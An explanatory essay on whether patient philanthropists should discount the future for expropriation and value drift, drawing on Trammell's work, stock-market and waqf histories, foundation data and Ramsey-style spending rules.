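# Expropriation and value drift as reasons for patient philanthropists to discount, with AI safety funding as the test case

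## Why a patient donor would discount the future at all

Patient philanthropy is the practice of investing charitable money, possibly for decades or centuries, to give it when it will do more good. A donor with $1,000 can give it to a charity today, or buy shares and give a larger sum later, even long after death through trustees. Compound growth makes waiting hard to dismiss, because at 5% a year $1,000 grows to about $131,000 in one century and about $17 million in two.

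Donors had argued for years about whether to give now or later, but mostly about delays of a decade or so. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, studied much longer delays in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) and in a working paper on causes with several funders, *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021). The 2020 paper concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. A few donors have acted on the idea. Inside Philanthropy (2021) described a new fund that started with $1 million, some of it from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and had a target of $100 million. Trammell sat on its four-person management committee.

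The longer money sits in a fund, the greater the risk that a state or a court will take it against the donor's wishes (expropriation), or that it will pass to people who spend it on aims the donor would have rejected (value drift). Both risks count against waiting, but how much they count depends on what the donor would gain by waiting.

### Impatience and the interest rate

Pure time preference means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later, and most people do this to some degree. A painful operation in ten years bothers almost nobody today, although it will hurt just as much then. People also tend to care less about their descendants than about themselves, which has much the same effect when the delay is longer than a lifetime.

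A discount rate is the yearly rate at which someone marks down the value of future benefits, for whatever reason. One reason is impatience, but even a perfectly patient person may discount a benefit because there is a real chance it will never arrive.

The interest rate is what the owner of a dollar earns by not spending it for a year. Real assets earn many different rates, but Trammell mostly uses a single low-risk rate, after inflation. He explained how it relates to impatience in a long podcast interview, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to…*. Suppose a dollar invested now becomes $1.06 next year. People will be richer by then, so it will take 4% more money to produce the same improvement in somebody's life. If people cared about next year as much as about this one, they would save more, and the extra savings would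 push the rate down towards 4%. It stays at 6% because they discount next year's wellbeing by about 2%. So four points of the interest rate cover the rising cost of helping someone, and the other two compensate savers for waiting.

### Trammell's argument

The first premise is that the interest rate nearly always exceeds the rate at which it gets more expensive to help people, because impatient people do most of the world's saving and borrowing. This gap doesn't depend on economic growth. If growth stopped, the interest rate and the cost of helping would both rise more slowly, but the gap would remain as long as people stayed impatient.

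The second premise is that the donor cares equally about a benefit whenever it comes and whoever gets it. Such a donor can earn the return paid for patience without giving up anything of value. In the example above, waiting a year lets the donor help people about 2% more, and waiting a century lets the donor help them about seven times as much.

Trammell gave Wiblin and colleagues a deliberately unfavorable example to show that the returns from waiting can eventually outweigh even the advantage of giving to the poorest people rather than the very rich. In his example, the fund grows at 4.4% a year while typical investors in rich countries get 2% richer each year. After 279 years, those investors are about 250 times richer than now, and the fund is about 165,000 times larger. Giving them the money would then create more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today.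 This assumes utilitarianism and that extra consumption still does some good for people that rich, which nobody can check. Trammell doesn't recommend the plan.

Land is a more everyday example. A buyer can purchase a plot and immediately lease it out for a hundred years. The lease brings in about 90% of the freehold price (the price of owning the land for good), so the buyer has in effect paid 10% for the plot from year 100 onwards. If the same terms held for the following century, the plot from year 200 onwards would cost about 1% of the freehold price. Trammell doesn't think land is necessarily the best investment, but uses the lease to illustrate how impatient people sell the distant future to patient ones. In *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge*, the charity Founders Pledge gave the same reason for considering its own fund.

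The lease also shows roughly how high the risk of loss can be before waiting stops being worthwhile. For the price of one plot now, the donor gets ten plots a century from now. If each plot has a 0.5% chance of being lost each year, the donor can expect to have about six of the ten left when the leases run out. At about 2.3% a year, the expected number is one, so waiting gains nothing. At 10% a year, it is less than a thousandth of a plot.

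Even a very patient donor should start spending at some point. Wiblin suggested to Trammell that a movement that only ever reinvests looks like a Ponzi scheme, and Trammell answered that spending has diminishing returns. An enormous fund has to pay for worse projects as well as the best ones. At some size, another year's growth adds so little to what the money can accomplish that it only offsets that year's risk of losing the fund. From then on, the donor should spend at a pace that keeps the gain from growth and the risk of loss in balance.

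Most causes have several other funders, most of them less patient, which gives a patient donor reason to start spending later. In the simplest versions of Trammell's model of this situation, the impatient funders do all the early spending and the patient ones do all the late spending. If others are already spending more on a cause today than a patient donor would choose, an extra dollar today is spent when money is least scarce. The patient donor's gain from waiting, compared with spending at an impatient pace, typically grows without limit as that donor's share of the initial budget shrinks towards zero. Trammell adds that a small patient donor among large impatient ones often does best to invest everything until rich enough to subsidise later spending by the others, for instance by promising to match what they give in twenty years' time.

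If a fund's returns beat world growth by two percentage points a year, its share of the world's wealth rises about 52-fold in 200 years. But a fund with a 0.5% yearly chance of being lost has only a 37% chance of lasting that long. If the yearly chance of loss is 10%, its chance of lasting is less than one in a billion.

### Objections to the premises

Some philosophers take pure time preference more seriously than Trammell does. Andreas Mogensen's *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?* asks whether a generation may favour those closest to it in time, much as people favour their kin. Mogensen answers some standard objections to the idea, then points out its apparent limitations. A donor who accepted it would have less reason to wait, because part of the return on waiting would compensate for a real loss to that donor.

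In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) argues from the recipients' point of view. Suppose a donor has $10 billion. If poor people receive it now and invest it at 7%, they will have $8.68 trillion in 2126. If a foundation invests it for them, they will get the same amount, but only in 2126. The recipients lose nothing by getting the money early, and if they would rather spend it on food and medicine, that is presumably because it does them more good.

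Trammell replied in a comment under the post on 29 December 2025 that a donor should serve the recipients and their descendants together, which means being "more patient than they prefer." So the two disagree about whether a donor may overrule the recipients' impatience. Trammell's view is easier to accept when the delay spans generations, since people not yet born have no say in how their great-grandparents use a cash transfer. When the delay falls within a single lifetime, a donor who follows his view comes closer to telling poor adults that they are wrong to want the money now.

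Another objection concerns donors who mainly want to improve the very long-run future. The benefit of waiting depends on how the interest rate compares with growth in the cost of raising someone's consumption, but the cost of preventing a catastrophe may change differently over time. The forum post *'Patient vs urgent longtermism' has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* argues that the case for patient philanthropy does not carry over straightforwardly to these donors, and tentatively advises them to spend rather than save at current margins.

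### The discounts that remain

A donor who rejects pure time preference still has reason to discount the future, because their resources might become worthless. *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate* gives three main ways this could happen: existential catastrophe, expropriation and value drift. Human extinction would leave nobody to help. Expropriation would take the money away, while value drift would leave it intact but no longer directed to the donor's cause. A fourth possibility is that people survive but money stops being useful, either because the economy has collapsed or because philanthropy has no problems left to solve, which some expect to result from advanced AI.

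Expropriation and value drift each have a hazard rate, the yearly probability that a fund which has survived so far is lost to that cause. When the rates are small, a donor can add them up to get the discount rate.

The hazard rate covers only total loss. Changes in the cost of doing good belong with the interest rate instead, because they alter what a surviving dollar buys. They can go either way. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that the charity evaluator GiveWell had gone from recommending a charity that saved a life for about $3,400 to one that did so for about $2,000. Bouchard imagines the opposite, a century in which the poorest countries reach today's American incomes and saving a life there comes to cost $7.5 million. A partial loss, such as a tax that takes a slice of the fund each year and leaves the rest to grow, also belongs with the interest rate.

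How much a risk weakens the case for waiting also depends on who else faces it. Trammell points out that if everybody knows there is a 1% yearly risk of extinction, lenders will ask for roughly one percentage point more interest, which leaves the patient donor about as well placed to wait as before. This doesn't help much with value drift, because when one foundation's trustees stop caring about its purpose, investors in general lose nothing and interest rates don't rise. The same is true of a law aimed at one kind of charitable trust. Since the fund isn't compensated for these private risks, a percentage point of drift can weaken the case for waiting more than a percentage point of well-known extinction risk.

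Trammell's 2020 abstract mentions neither expropriation nor value drift. It refers to a discount rate that can vary over time, and his conclusions rest on impatience and on the behaviour of other funders. But when Wiblin and colleagues asked him about the two risks, he called them "certainly a big factor" and said that the rate could always be high enough to justify spending everything at once. His very tentative estimate was half a percent a year. He added that if drift alone exceeds the impatience built into the interest rate, the case for investing for the rich people of 279 years from now fails, because the risk affects the donor exactly as impatience would.

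The two risks also limit how far ahead a patient donor needs to look. Trammell thinks critics of waiting need only show that this century is the most important of the next ten, since few funds would last much longer than that. They don't need the much stronger claim they sometimes make, that this century is the most important in history.

By December 2025 he was stating the conclusion quite modestly. In a comment on Bouchard's post, he wrote that the argument is compatible with a significant risk of expropriation each year, with interest rates that sometimes fall below economic growth, and with giving now being better than waiting exactly 100 years. It implies only that, until patient funders supply a large share of the cause's money, there is probably some future time when giving would do more good than it would now. This weaker claim holds at almost any hazard rate below the extra return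 investors earn for being patient, but it gives much less support to a fund meant to last for centuries.

### How much to spend each year

A donor does not have to choose between spending everything and spending nothing. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how a saver should spread spending over time, and a version of his result applies to a philanthropist who is the only funder of a cause, or who coordinates fully with the others:

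share of capital spent per year = (r(η − 1) + δ)/η

Here r is the yearly interest rate and δ (delta) is the discount rate, which for a donor without pure time preference is the sum of the hazard rates. η (eta) measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. Doubling the year's spending cuts the good done by the next dollar to a half if η = 1 and to a quarter if η = 2.

Under the best plan, a donor gains nothing by moving a dollar of spending from this year to the next. The moved dollar grows at rate r, but the donor discounts it at rate δ, so the value of an extra dollar of spending must fall at rate r − δ. That happens when spending grows at (r − δ)/η a year. If the donor always spends the same share of the capital, capital and spending both grow at r minus that share. Setting the two growth rates for spending equal gives a share of r − (r − δ)/η, which is the rule above rearranged.

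With an interest rate of 5%, it gives these results for a low and a high hazard:

| | δ = 0.5% | δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | spend 0.5%; the fund grows 4.5% a year | spend 10%; the fund shrinks 5% a year |
| η = 2 | spend 2.75%; the fund grows 2.25% a year | spend 7.5%; the fund shrinks 2.5% a year |

In the top row, the donor spends at exactly the hazard rate, whatever the interest rate. Better returns are a reason to save, but they also mean that the fund will be richer later, when an extra dollar will do less good, and with η = 1 these two effects cancel. With η = 2 the second effect is stronger. The low-hazard donor spends more than five times as much now as with η = 1, because the fund will be rich later anyway. The high-hazard donor spends somewhat less than with η = 1, to leave enough for the years in which the fund survives.

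Trammell gave Wiblin and colleagues the top row as a rule of thumb for ordinary times: donors should add up the yearly rates of extinction, drift and expropriation, and spend that share of their assets each year. Assets here include everything the donors could draw on, including the present value of their future income. He roughly estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good, were spending about 5% of their assets a year. That would be right if the discount rate were 5%, but he thought that was quite high, so he leaned towards saving more. He also gave roughly a one-in-three chance that within five years he would wish he had recommended saving less.

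### One dollar over a century

A dollar invested at 5% and left untouched grows to about $131 in 100 years. If the fund has a 0.5% chance of total loss each year, it has a 61% chance of lasting the century, and the dollar's expected value at the end falls to about $80. If the yearly chance of loss is 10%, the fund has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving, and the expected value is about a third of a cent.

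If the donor can't tell which of these hazards applies and thinks 0.5% and 10% a year are equally likely, the dollar's expected value is about $40, nearly all of it from the case where the hazard is 0.5%. Using the average hazard of 5.25% a year would put the value at only about 60 cents. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that uncertainty about drift and expropriation therefore makes investing look better in expectation than a single middling estimate of the risk would.

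Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, pointed out that the donor has the most money in the cases where it survives and multiplies, so each dollar does less good there. Trammell agreed that this belongs in the model, but replied that nobody knows how steeply the returns fall either, so most of the expected value lies in the cases where they fall slowly. This is a good answer for a cause that could absorb any amount of money, but if a cause has a limited number of useful projects, the $40 overstates what the donor gets by waiting.

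## Expropriation: how funds are seized and how often

The clearest case of expropriation is a revolution that abolishes private property. A ruler can also seize the property of one kind of institution while protecting everyone else's, as Henry VIII did when he dissolved England's monasteries around 1540. Sir Thomas Pope, who was among those who profited most, later became a noted philanthropist (All About Estates, *The US Endowment Crisis and Tudor Oligarchs*). But the monasteries' donors hadn't chosen his causes, so from their point of view the money was lost.

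A yearly tax, even a heavy one, takes only part of a fund and acts like a lower interest rate. Charities are usually exempt from such taxes, but All About Estates warns that the exemption depends on a political consensus and is more fragile than people think. A one-off measure can also cause only a partial loss, as when the US government made its citizens sell their gold for less than the market price.

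Courts can override a donor's plans without taking anything for the state. In the 1940s and 1950s, the New York lawyer Jonathan Holdeen set up trusts in Pennsylvania that were supposed to grow for hundreds of years, until they held trillions of dollars and could pay for the whole state government. A judge overrode the plan in 1977. In a case like this, the donor loses only the growth if the court makes the trust pay its income to charities the donor chose, but loses everything if the money goes to a cause the donor would have rejected.

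A law against accumulating charitable wealth makes a fund spend earlier than the donor wanted, but it doesn't seize the money, which still goes to the donor's cause. It therefore works more like a deadline than a yearly chance of losing everything. Founders Pledge, listing the risks to its own proposed fund, counted both legal changes and existential catastrophes as expropriation. These risks are very different, since trustees who see a new law coming can give the money away before it takes effect.

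### The stock-market estimate

In *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* (2020), Michael Dickens calculated the risk of expropriation from a yearbook by Dimson, Marsh and Staunton that follows the stock markets of 23 countries from 1900 to 2018. Investors lost everything in two of them, Russia and China, in communist revolutions. That comes to about 0.07% a year, or 0.05% when weighting countries by market size. Dickens thought the risk in rich countries was lower still, because Russia and China were poor and unstable at the time and investors could have seen some of the danger coming. The yearbook leaves out Cuba and some other countries where governments seized private wealth, but it covers 98% of the world's market value.

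Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they were independent, any true rate between about 0.01% and 0.27% a year could plausibly have produced two losses in some 2,700 country-years. Over a century, a rate of 0.07% means a 7% chance of losing everything, and a rate of 0.27% means a 24% chance.

The bigger problem is that a stock index tracks the value of companies, whoever owns them. If a state confiscates one foundation's shares, the new owner collects the dividends and the index doesn't move. If a state nationalises a single industry, such as AI, the index falls a little, but a fund invested only in that industry may lose everything.

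Dickens doubled 0.05% to 0.1% to allow for this gap, though he suspected this was too much. He had no data for the doubling and reasoned only that any one holder is unlikely to be among the targets. That is fair for an ordinary saver, but a fund that has announced its plan to hold money for centuries is hardly a random holder. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a somewhat higher risk for donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors suggest the grants), though only a few people had answered. In his later post, *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, Dickens conceded that one can only speculate about expropriation risk. He proposed starting instead from the discount rate seen in financial markets and adjusting for how philanthropists differ from other investors. But targeted seizure is one of those differences, so market rates don't measure that risk either.

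### The dispute over waqfs

A longer record comes from the waqf, an endowment under Islamic law. The founder permanently gives up a property, traditionally land or buildings, and its income pays for a chosen service such as a mosque, school or soup kitchen. Kuran, in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001), cites an estimate that about 20,000 waqfs were operating in the Ottoman Empire at the end of the eighteenth century, with a combined income equal to a third of the state's revenue.

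The essayist Gwern Branwen regards the fate of waqfs as close to decisive evidence against funds meant to last for ever. Gwern argues that there must have been many thousands of waqfs and that very few survive. None of the endowed temples and hospitals of the Greco-Roman world are known to survive. Gwern also cites an estimate that 99% of businesses and organisations die within a century. That is about 4.5% a year, a rate at which the chance of lasting a thousand years is one in a hundred billion billion.

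Trammell replied in his 2020 paper, suggesting among other things that many founders may never have intended their charities to be permanent. Gwern's argument is stronger on this point, at least for waqfs, because Islamic law required them to be permanent. *The Role of Legal Doctrine in the Decline of the Islamic Waqf* (Schoenblum, 1999) explains that if someone endowed a house for the poor for only twenty years, the endowment was void from the start.

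Trammell's main reply is statistical. If there is a 0.5% chance each year of a conquest or some other wave of expropriation that takes every waqf in a region, a waqf has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If a billion-dollar waqf were divided into a billion one-dollar waqfs, there would very probably be none left after a thousand years, and someone who counted each as a separate trial would conclude that the chance of survival was less than one in a billion. Gwern objected that real waqfs had separate managers, tasks and endowments, so some correlation between failures would widen the error bars without changing the percentage that failed. Trammell answered that the split was only meant to illustrate that any number of closures can fit a fairly low hazard rate if they happen together.

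Trammell's logic is right. If one wave of expropriation takes every fund in a region, its 20,000 lost waqfs count as a single observation. An annual hazard of 0.5% would leave no survivors after a thousand years in 99.3% of cases, and a hazard of 5% would do so practically always, so the lack of survivors barely helps distinguish the two rates. For the same reason, it is no evidence for the 0.5% figure, which Trammell took from a quick look at old institutions and which would still let hardly any fund last a thousand years.

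It would help more to know how old the waqfs were when they failed, and why they failed. At an annual hazard of 0.5%, half of all funds fail within about 140 years, compared with about 14 years at 5%.

In Kuran's history, seizures came in waves, especially after a conquest or a change of dynasty. In calmer times the waqfs were fairly safe. In the 250 years before the Ottomans took Egypt in 1517, at least six of its Mamluk rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs, and judges largely stopped them. In the 1470s the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II turned hundreds of waqf villages into state property to pay for his army and public works, but his son gave them back.

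Seizures were much worse in the nineteenth century. Egypt nationalised its existing waqf land in 1812, and in 1829 the new Greek government took waqf land covering about a third of the country. Ten years later, the Ottoman government put all the empire's waqfs under a ministry, which spent their pooled income on palaces, streetcars and foreign debt. In the twentieth century, Turkey, Syria and Egypt abolished family waqfs, which mainly supported the founder's relatives, and Syria's law applied even to existing ones. Schoenblum sees these laws partly as a way for new rulers to get rid of rival centres of wealth.

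But many waqfs had decayed long before any government seized them. In fourteenth-century Shiraz, corrupt managers had taken over nearly everything the city's 500 waqfs owned. Elsewhere, tenants renewed their leases so often that their descendants claimed the property as their own. Only a fifth of cash waqfs, which lent money at interest instead of holding land, lasted more than a century. Murat Çizakça, the economic historian whom Kuran cites for this figure, blames the fixed interest rates they had to charge. That survival rate implies a hazard of about 1.6% a year, between Trammell's 0.5% and the 4.5% implied by Gwern's estimate.

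These failures look much more like the separate deaths Gwern had in mind. They also made the waves of mass confiscation possible, because in Kuran's view governments could attempt them only after corruption had discredited the whole system. If so, the hazard wasn't constant, and a long quiet period didn't guarantee safety.

Waqfs are an imperfect guide to a modern charitable fund, though. Adıgüzel and Kuran (2024) studied Istanbul waqf deeds from 1453 to 1923 and found that founders outside the sultan's circle used them mainly to shelter wealth, because rulers regularly confiscated ordinary private property. In *The Institutional Foundations of Religious Politics*, Bazzi, Koehler-Derrick and Marx found that rural elites in Indonesia moved large amounts of land into waqfs in the early 1960s to keep it from the state, and that waqf land is more common in regions where the threat of expropriation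 was greater. Waqfs therefore tend to come from places where expropriation was already likely, so their losses probably overstate the risk to a fund in a country with secure property rights. Their founders also meant the income to be spent, so few would be expected to grow, although Gwern counts the lack of growth against them.

### Whether the risk grows with the fund

Gwern also argues that the larger a fortune grows, the more it attracts people who want to seize it. The Catholic Church once owned about a quarter of England, and lost its land even though property there was otherwise remarkably secure. Japan's Buddhist monasteries became military powers and eventually fought the warlord Oda Nobunaga. On this view, a fund as rich as a country has an expected lifespan no longer than a country's.

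Citing the philosopher David Thorstad, Bouchard writes that patient philanthropy is already illegal in most Western democracies. In a comment, Bouchard also puts the chance of a ban at about 100%, even in countries like England, if patient foundations try to gather as much wealth and power as simple extrapolation implies.

The claim about existing law is too strong if it means that charities can't build up wealth. Galle (2016) reports in *Pay It Forward?* that American foundations and similar bodies held about $1 trillion in investments and spent only a tiny fraction of it each year. He argues that the law was critical in encouraging this build-up. Holdeen's trusts ran into trouble with a far more extreme plan.

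The forecast of a future ban is harder to dismiss, because Trammell accepts part of the reasoning behind it. When Wiblin and colleagues raised the worry that one patient group might take control of the world, he agreed that this was possible, and a risk for anyone who didn't share the group's values. People who see that risk have reason to vote for a ban. Trammell told Bouchard that his paper speculated about many such questions, and that he thought they probably didn't outweigh the case for waiting, but might. He has also questioned whether the rich are especially exposed, comparing the seizure of Church property with pogroms. Gwern found this unconvincing because the poor have almost nothing to seize.

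Even if the risk of expropriation rises with a fund's size, that only justifies stopping its growth at some point, and philanthropists could still start one. A fund that begins with $1 million and earns 5% a year needs about 190 years to reach $10 billion, which is only 1% of the total Galle reports for American philanthropy.

A large fund could also split itself up. This helps if governments target the biggest fortunes, but not if they target a whole category, as the Ottoman government did in 1839. In that case, the pieces have to be in different countries. Dickens gives the example of two donors with the same values, one in France and one in Australia. If France has a communist revolution, they lose half of the money they care about instead of all of it.

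Spreading money across several holders gives similar protection when a government or court targets one of them. In 2020 Open Philanthropy controlled most of the money explicitly committed to effective altruism, so losing it would have been close to a total loss for the movement. Dickens thought large donors rarely hand most of their money to others because they don't trust them to keep the same values or choose grants well. He suggested donors could instead spin off new organisations run by their existing staff, though this has its own complications.

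The other option is to pay for protection. A fund can hire lawyers, lobby or buy property abroad. It can also win supporters by spending some of its money on them, which is roughly what waqfs did. Kuran argues that rulers tolerated the lost tax revenue because founders supplied public services, and the many people who benefited were likely to resist a mass seizure. A fund that pays out nothing for a century will have few beneficiaries to defend it.

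Protection against expropriation can be expensive. Dickens notes that the investment writer William Bernstein thought it wasn't worth the cost for individuals, and Dickens suspects the same is true for philanthropists. But it might be worthwhile for a fund large enough to face a serious hazard, because the fund would be paying a steady cost to lower its risk of losing everything.

### Total and partial loss

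Splitting a fund into several with independent risks makes losing everything less likely, but it doesn't change the amount a donor can expect to keep. At a 2% risk of loss each year, a single fund has about an even chance of lasting 35 years. If the donor divides the money equally among ten such funds, about five will survive on average, and the chance of losing all ten is about one in a thousand.

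With a very large number of small funds, the donor would lose almost exactly 2% of the money every year, and the gamble would turn into a lower return. The two cases enter the rule for yearly spending, (r(η − 1) + δ)/η, in different places. If all the money is in one fund, the hazard is added to the discount rate δ. If it is spread over many independent funds, the hazard comes off the interest rate r. With an interest rate of 5% and other discounts of 1%, the donor should spend these shares each year:

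| | No hazard (r = 5%, δ = 1%) | Total loss (r = 5%, δ = 3%) | Partial loss (r = 3%, δ = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| η = 2 | 3% | 4% | 2% |

At η = 2, the two kinds of loss have opposite effects on how fast a donor should spend. A donor with one fund should spend faster than if there were no hazard, because money left for later may never get used. A donor with many funds can count on having something to spend every year, but less than without the hazard, and so should save more for later years. At η = 1, the share spent each year doesn't depend on the interest rate, so partial loss doesn't change it.

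The donor with one fund starts by spending more, but spending grows at the same rate in both cases for as long as that fund survives. The growth rate depends on r − δ, which is 2% whether the hazard raises δ or lowers r.

One reader asked Dickens why partial losses shouldn't count as expropriation, since two chances of losing half the money seem about as bad as one chance of losing all of it. He replied that good returns can make up for any partial loss, but a fund that has lost everything has nothing left to invest.

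In practice a donor will face both kinds of risk. Suppose that half a percentage point of the 2% hazard comes from events that would take every fund at once, and the rest from events that affect the funds separately. Then δ is 1.5% and r is 3.5%, and the donor should spend 1.5% a year at η = 1 or 2.5% at η = 2.

All these figures omit whatever happens after a total loss. That makes sense for extinction, but after a seizure there are still people who need help, and the donor has nothing to give them. With η at 1 or above, the standard formulas give zero spending a value of negative infinity, so including those years would make every plan with any risk of total loss look equally bad. Dickens tried a version in which zero spending has a value of zero and got about the same spending schedule, though he called the analysis very preliminary.

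Leaving those years out doesn't change how fast the donor should spend, provided that spending doesn't affect the hazard. If bigger funds are more likely to be targets, spending lowers the hazard, and the donor should spend faster than the table suggests. The omission matters more when the donor is deciding whether to split the fund. At η = 2 the standard formula gives every level of spending a negative value, so the missing years, which count as zero, come out better than any year in which the fund survives. The donor therefore can't use the sum to work out how much it is worth paying to avoid a total loss.

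## Value drift: how a fund can leave its donor's aims

Value drift occurs when the people who control a fund change their aims in a way the donor would reject. The donor can then lose the fund without any government or court interfering, and often without anyone breaking the law.

Some people think drift is practically certain. GiveWell's *How to get your values violated* (2007) argues that donors who endow a permanent foundation might as well throw the money away, because by the third generation its staff will have no more in common with them than their dentist does. It presents this as common sense and gives no figures for how fast drift happens.

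### Poor management and moral learning

A fund can lose money without drifting from its donor's aims. Gwern gives the example of the estate of Wellington Burt, an American lumber baron. Its trustees turned about $400 million, adjusted for inflation, into about $100 million over almost a century of enormous growth in the US economy, a loss of roughly 1.5% a year. They made only minor payouts, and there was no scandal or seizure. Nothing in Gwern's account suggests that the trustees adopted new aims. A donor who worries about trustees like these should account for them by lowering the expected return r, without changing the discount rate δ.

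Drift is hard to tell from learning. ScotsCare, a charity about 400 years old, exists to help poor Scots in London, and Wiblin and colleagues suggest that its funds may have outgrown the number of Scots who need them. If its trustees wanted to help other poor Londoners too, they would have to judge what the founder intended. Trammell said it's hard to know whether the founder cared about Scots in particular or had just noticed a serious problem of the time. If the founder cared about Scots in particular, helping others would be drift. Otherwise, limiting the money to Scots would defeat the founder's purpose.

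Wiblin and colleagues also say that the Rhodes Scholarships were originally open only to white men. Cecil Rhodes's will was less clear about race, but it did exclude women, who became eligible only after a change in the law. Rhodes might well have objected. If so, admitting women counts as value drift under the definition above, although hardly anyone today would call it a loss.

A living donor can ask whether they would still object to a change in the fund's aims after hearing the reasons for it. Only changes they would still reject belong in the discount rate. If the aims have a 2% chance of changing each year, and the donor would come to accept three out of four changes, drift adds 0.5 percentage points to the discount rate rather than 2. The changes the donor would accept are, if anything, a reason to wait.

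Trammell thinks such improvements are likely. Most of us believe we could do more good with the money of the past thousand years' philanthropists than they did, so we should expect our successors to do better with ours. This argument is convincing for factual knowledge, such as how diseases spread, but less so for values. We judge past donors by the values we happen to have inherited, and we would probably approve of the outcome whichever way history had gone. A donor from 1600 might consider the changes in values since then to be drift.

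### Institutions that aimed to last

Trammell's estimate of 0.5% a year covers drift and expropriation together. He based it on what he called a cursory look at foundations and other institutions from the past thousand years, mostly the past few hundred, and he hadn't written it up. He counted those that had fairly clear values and explicitly aimed to last, and judged that they typically went about 200 years before drifting.

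Medieval religious orders were one of his examples. An order would start out taking its vows of poverty seriously, and 200 years later it would have palaces. Reformers would then start a new branch to restore the founders' simplicity, but the money stayed with the old one.

Trammell left out family trusts, which had done badly, because he thought a large professional foundation wouldn't resemble one. He also mentioned the Rockefeller Foundation as one that had kept to its mission, but it dates from 1913, so it is weak evidence about lasting two centuries. At a hazard of 0.5% a year, a foundation has about a 58% chance of lasting 107 years, Rockefeller's age in 2020. At 1% a year the chance is still 34%, so a few survivors of this age are consistent with either rate. Institutions that failed early are also easier to overlook, which probably makes the estimated hazard too low.

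An average of 200 years doesn't show when drift happens, either. If the risk is the same every year, about a fifth of funds will drift within 50 years. If trustees gradually move away from the founder's aims, as the monks apparently did, few funds will drift that early, but most will have drifted by their third century. In that case, 0.5% a year is too high for a donor who wants to wait thirty years and too low for one who wants to wait a thousand.

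Dickens found a similar figure in researcher Anders Sandberg's estimate that a nation has a 0.5% chance of ceasing to exist each year. But it is easier for an institution to survive than to keep its values. The Catholic Church, for example, has survived since the eleventh century but now promotes quite different things.

### Individual donors

Individuals seem to drift much faster. Dickens put the rate at about 10% a year, based on surveys of people in effective altruism. An analysis of surveys from 2014 to 2018 suggested that about 60% of people were still involved after four to five years, a loss of 10 to 12% a year. One person polled their own contacts and found that 45% remained after five years, a loss of about 15% a year. The last two estimates cover people's first few years in a movement, when they are probably most likely to leave.

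Researchers can't easily tell from these figures who has lost interest and who has just stopped answering surveys. They overstate drift if they count everyone who doesn't reply as lost, but they probably understate it if they leave those people out, since people who have lost interest are less likely to fill in a survey.

The same problem affects records from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away at least a tenth of their income. *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* charts how many members still report their donations, but one reader commented that they had kept the pledge for ten years while barely reporting. Another comment suggested that first-year reporting had gone up because more new members give through the organisation's own website, which records donations automatically. If that's right, reporting can rise without any change in members' commitment.

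Newer data doesn't settle the matter. Giving What We Can estimated that only about 59% of pledgers record a donation even in their first year, when few of them can have changed their values. Its evaluation covering 2020 to 2022 found that members gave more on average as their pledges got older, even if everyone without a recorded donation had given nothing. The organisation had expected the opposite. Members who keep their pledge may earn more as they get older, which would make up for those who drop out. Giving What We Can now expects the average pledger to give about $100,000 between signing and retiring. Many members also joined too recently to reveal much about retention. Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* counted about 900 new pledges in 2024 alone.

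For a cause, losing money matters more than losing people. Dickens mentions a survey in which wealthier people drifted less, so the share of money lost each year is probably below 10%. A donor dropping out is also only a partial loss, because others with the same values carry on.

### When the last donor dies

The most careful evidence on foundations comes from *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (Galle 2021), which uses a directory of large US foundations that listed each one's donors and whether they were still alive. The main sample covers about 6,200 foundations from 1960 to 1992, plus 1998. Galle compared each foundation before and after its last living donor died. The timing of a death is fairly random, and a foundation's size, mission and staff rarely change overnight, so a sudden shift at that point probably comes from losing the donor's supervision.

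After the last donor's death, overhead, meaning costs other than grants, rose by about 12%, from an average of 16.5% of spending to about 18.5%. The share of assets paid out each year fell by about 7%, or 0.6 percentage points from an average of 9.1%. The plausible ranges are wide, from 4% to 21% for overhead and from 2% to 12% for payout. In a smaller sample with fuller tax data, the overhead effect was nearly twice as large. The payout effect was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

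Galle considered other explanations. Donors may have worked for their foundations unpaid, so that the foundations had to hire someone when they died. If so, overhead should also rise when one of two living donors dies. He found no measurable effect there, though the estimate was too imprecise to exclude a substantial one. He also couldn't rule out that some donors want their foundation to pay their heirs a salary.

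He didn't measure whether foundations changed causes, which is what most donors would worry about. He suspects that managers stray even further from donors' aims when choosing causes, since a choice of cause is harder to monitor than a budget, but he has no data on this. The overhead effect is small. Two extra percentage points of overhead reduce the amount reaching grantees each year by about 2.4%, roughly the same loss as five years of a 0.5% annual hazard.

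The fall in payout may not be bad for a patient donor, who wants the fund to spend slowly. Galle thinks managers prefer slow spending partly because it protects their safe, comfortable jobs. Such managers would suit a patient donor well until it was time to spend the money.

### Safeguards and their costs

One way to prevent drift is to fix the fund's purpose in its charter. *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, a philosophy article, explains that trustees and courts can bind a charitable trust's assets to its founder's wishes forever, even after the founder dies. Trammell thinks this suits somebody who is completely sure of a simple moral theory, who could write it into the charter and make it easy to sue trustees who depart from it.

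But a narrow purpose can become outdated. Readers of Founders Pledge (2020), the proposal for a long-term fund, gave the example of Benjamin Franklin, who left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to married men under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship and found two people to co-sign. By 1990 the funds held over $5 million in Boston and $2.3 million in Philadelphia, but few people would now choose that purpose for the money. A broad purpose such as "do the most good" lasts longer, but as Wiblin pointed out, trustees who spend the money on themselves could claim to be following it.

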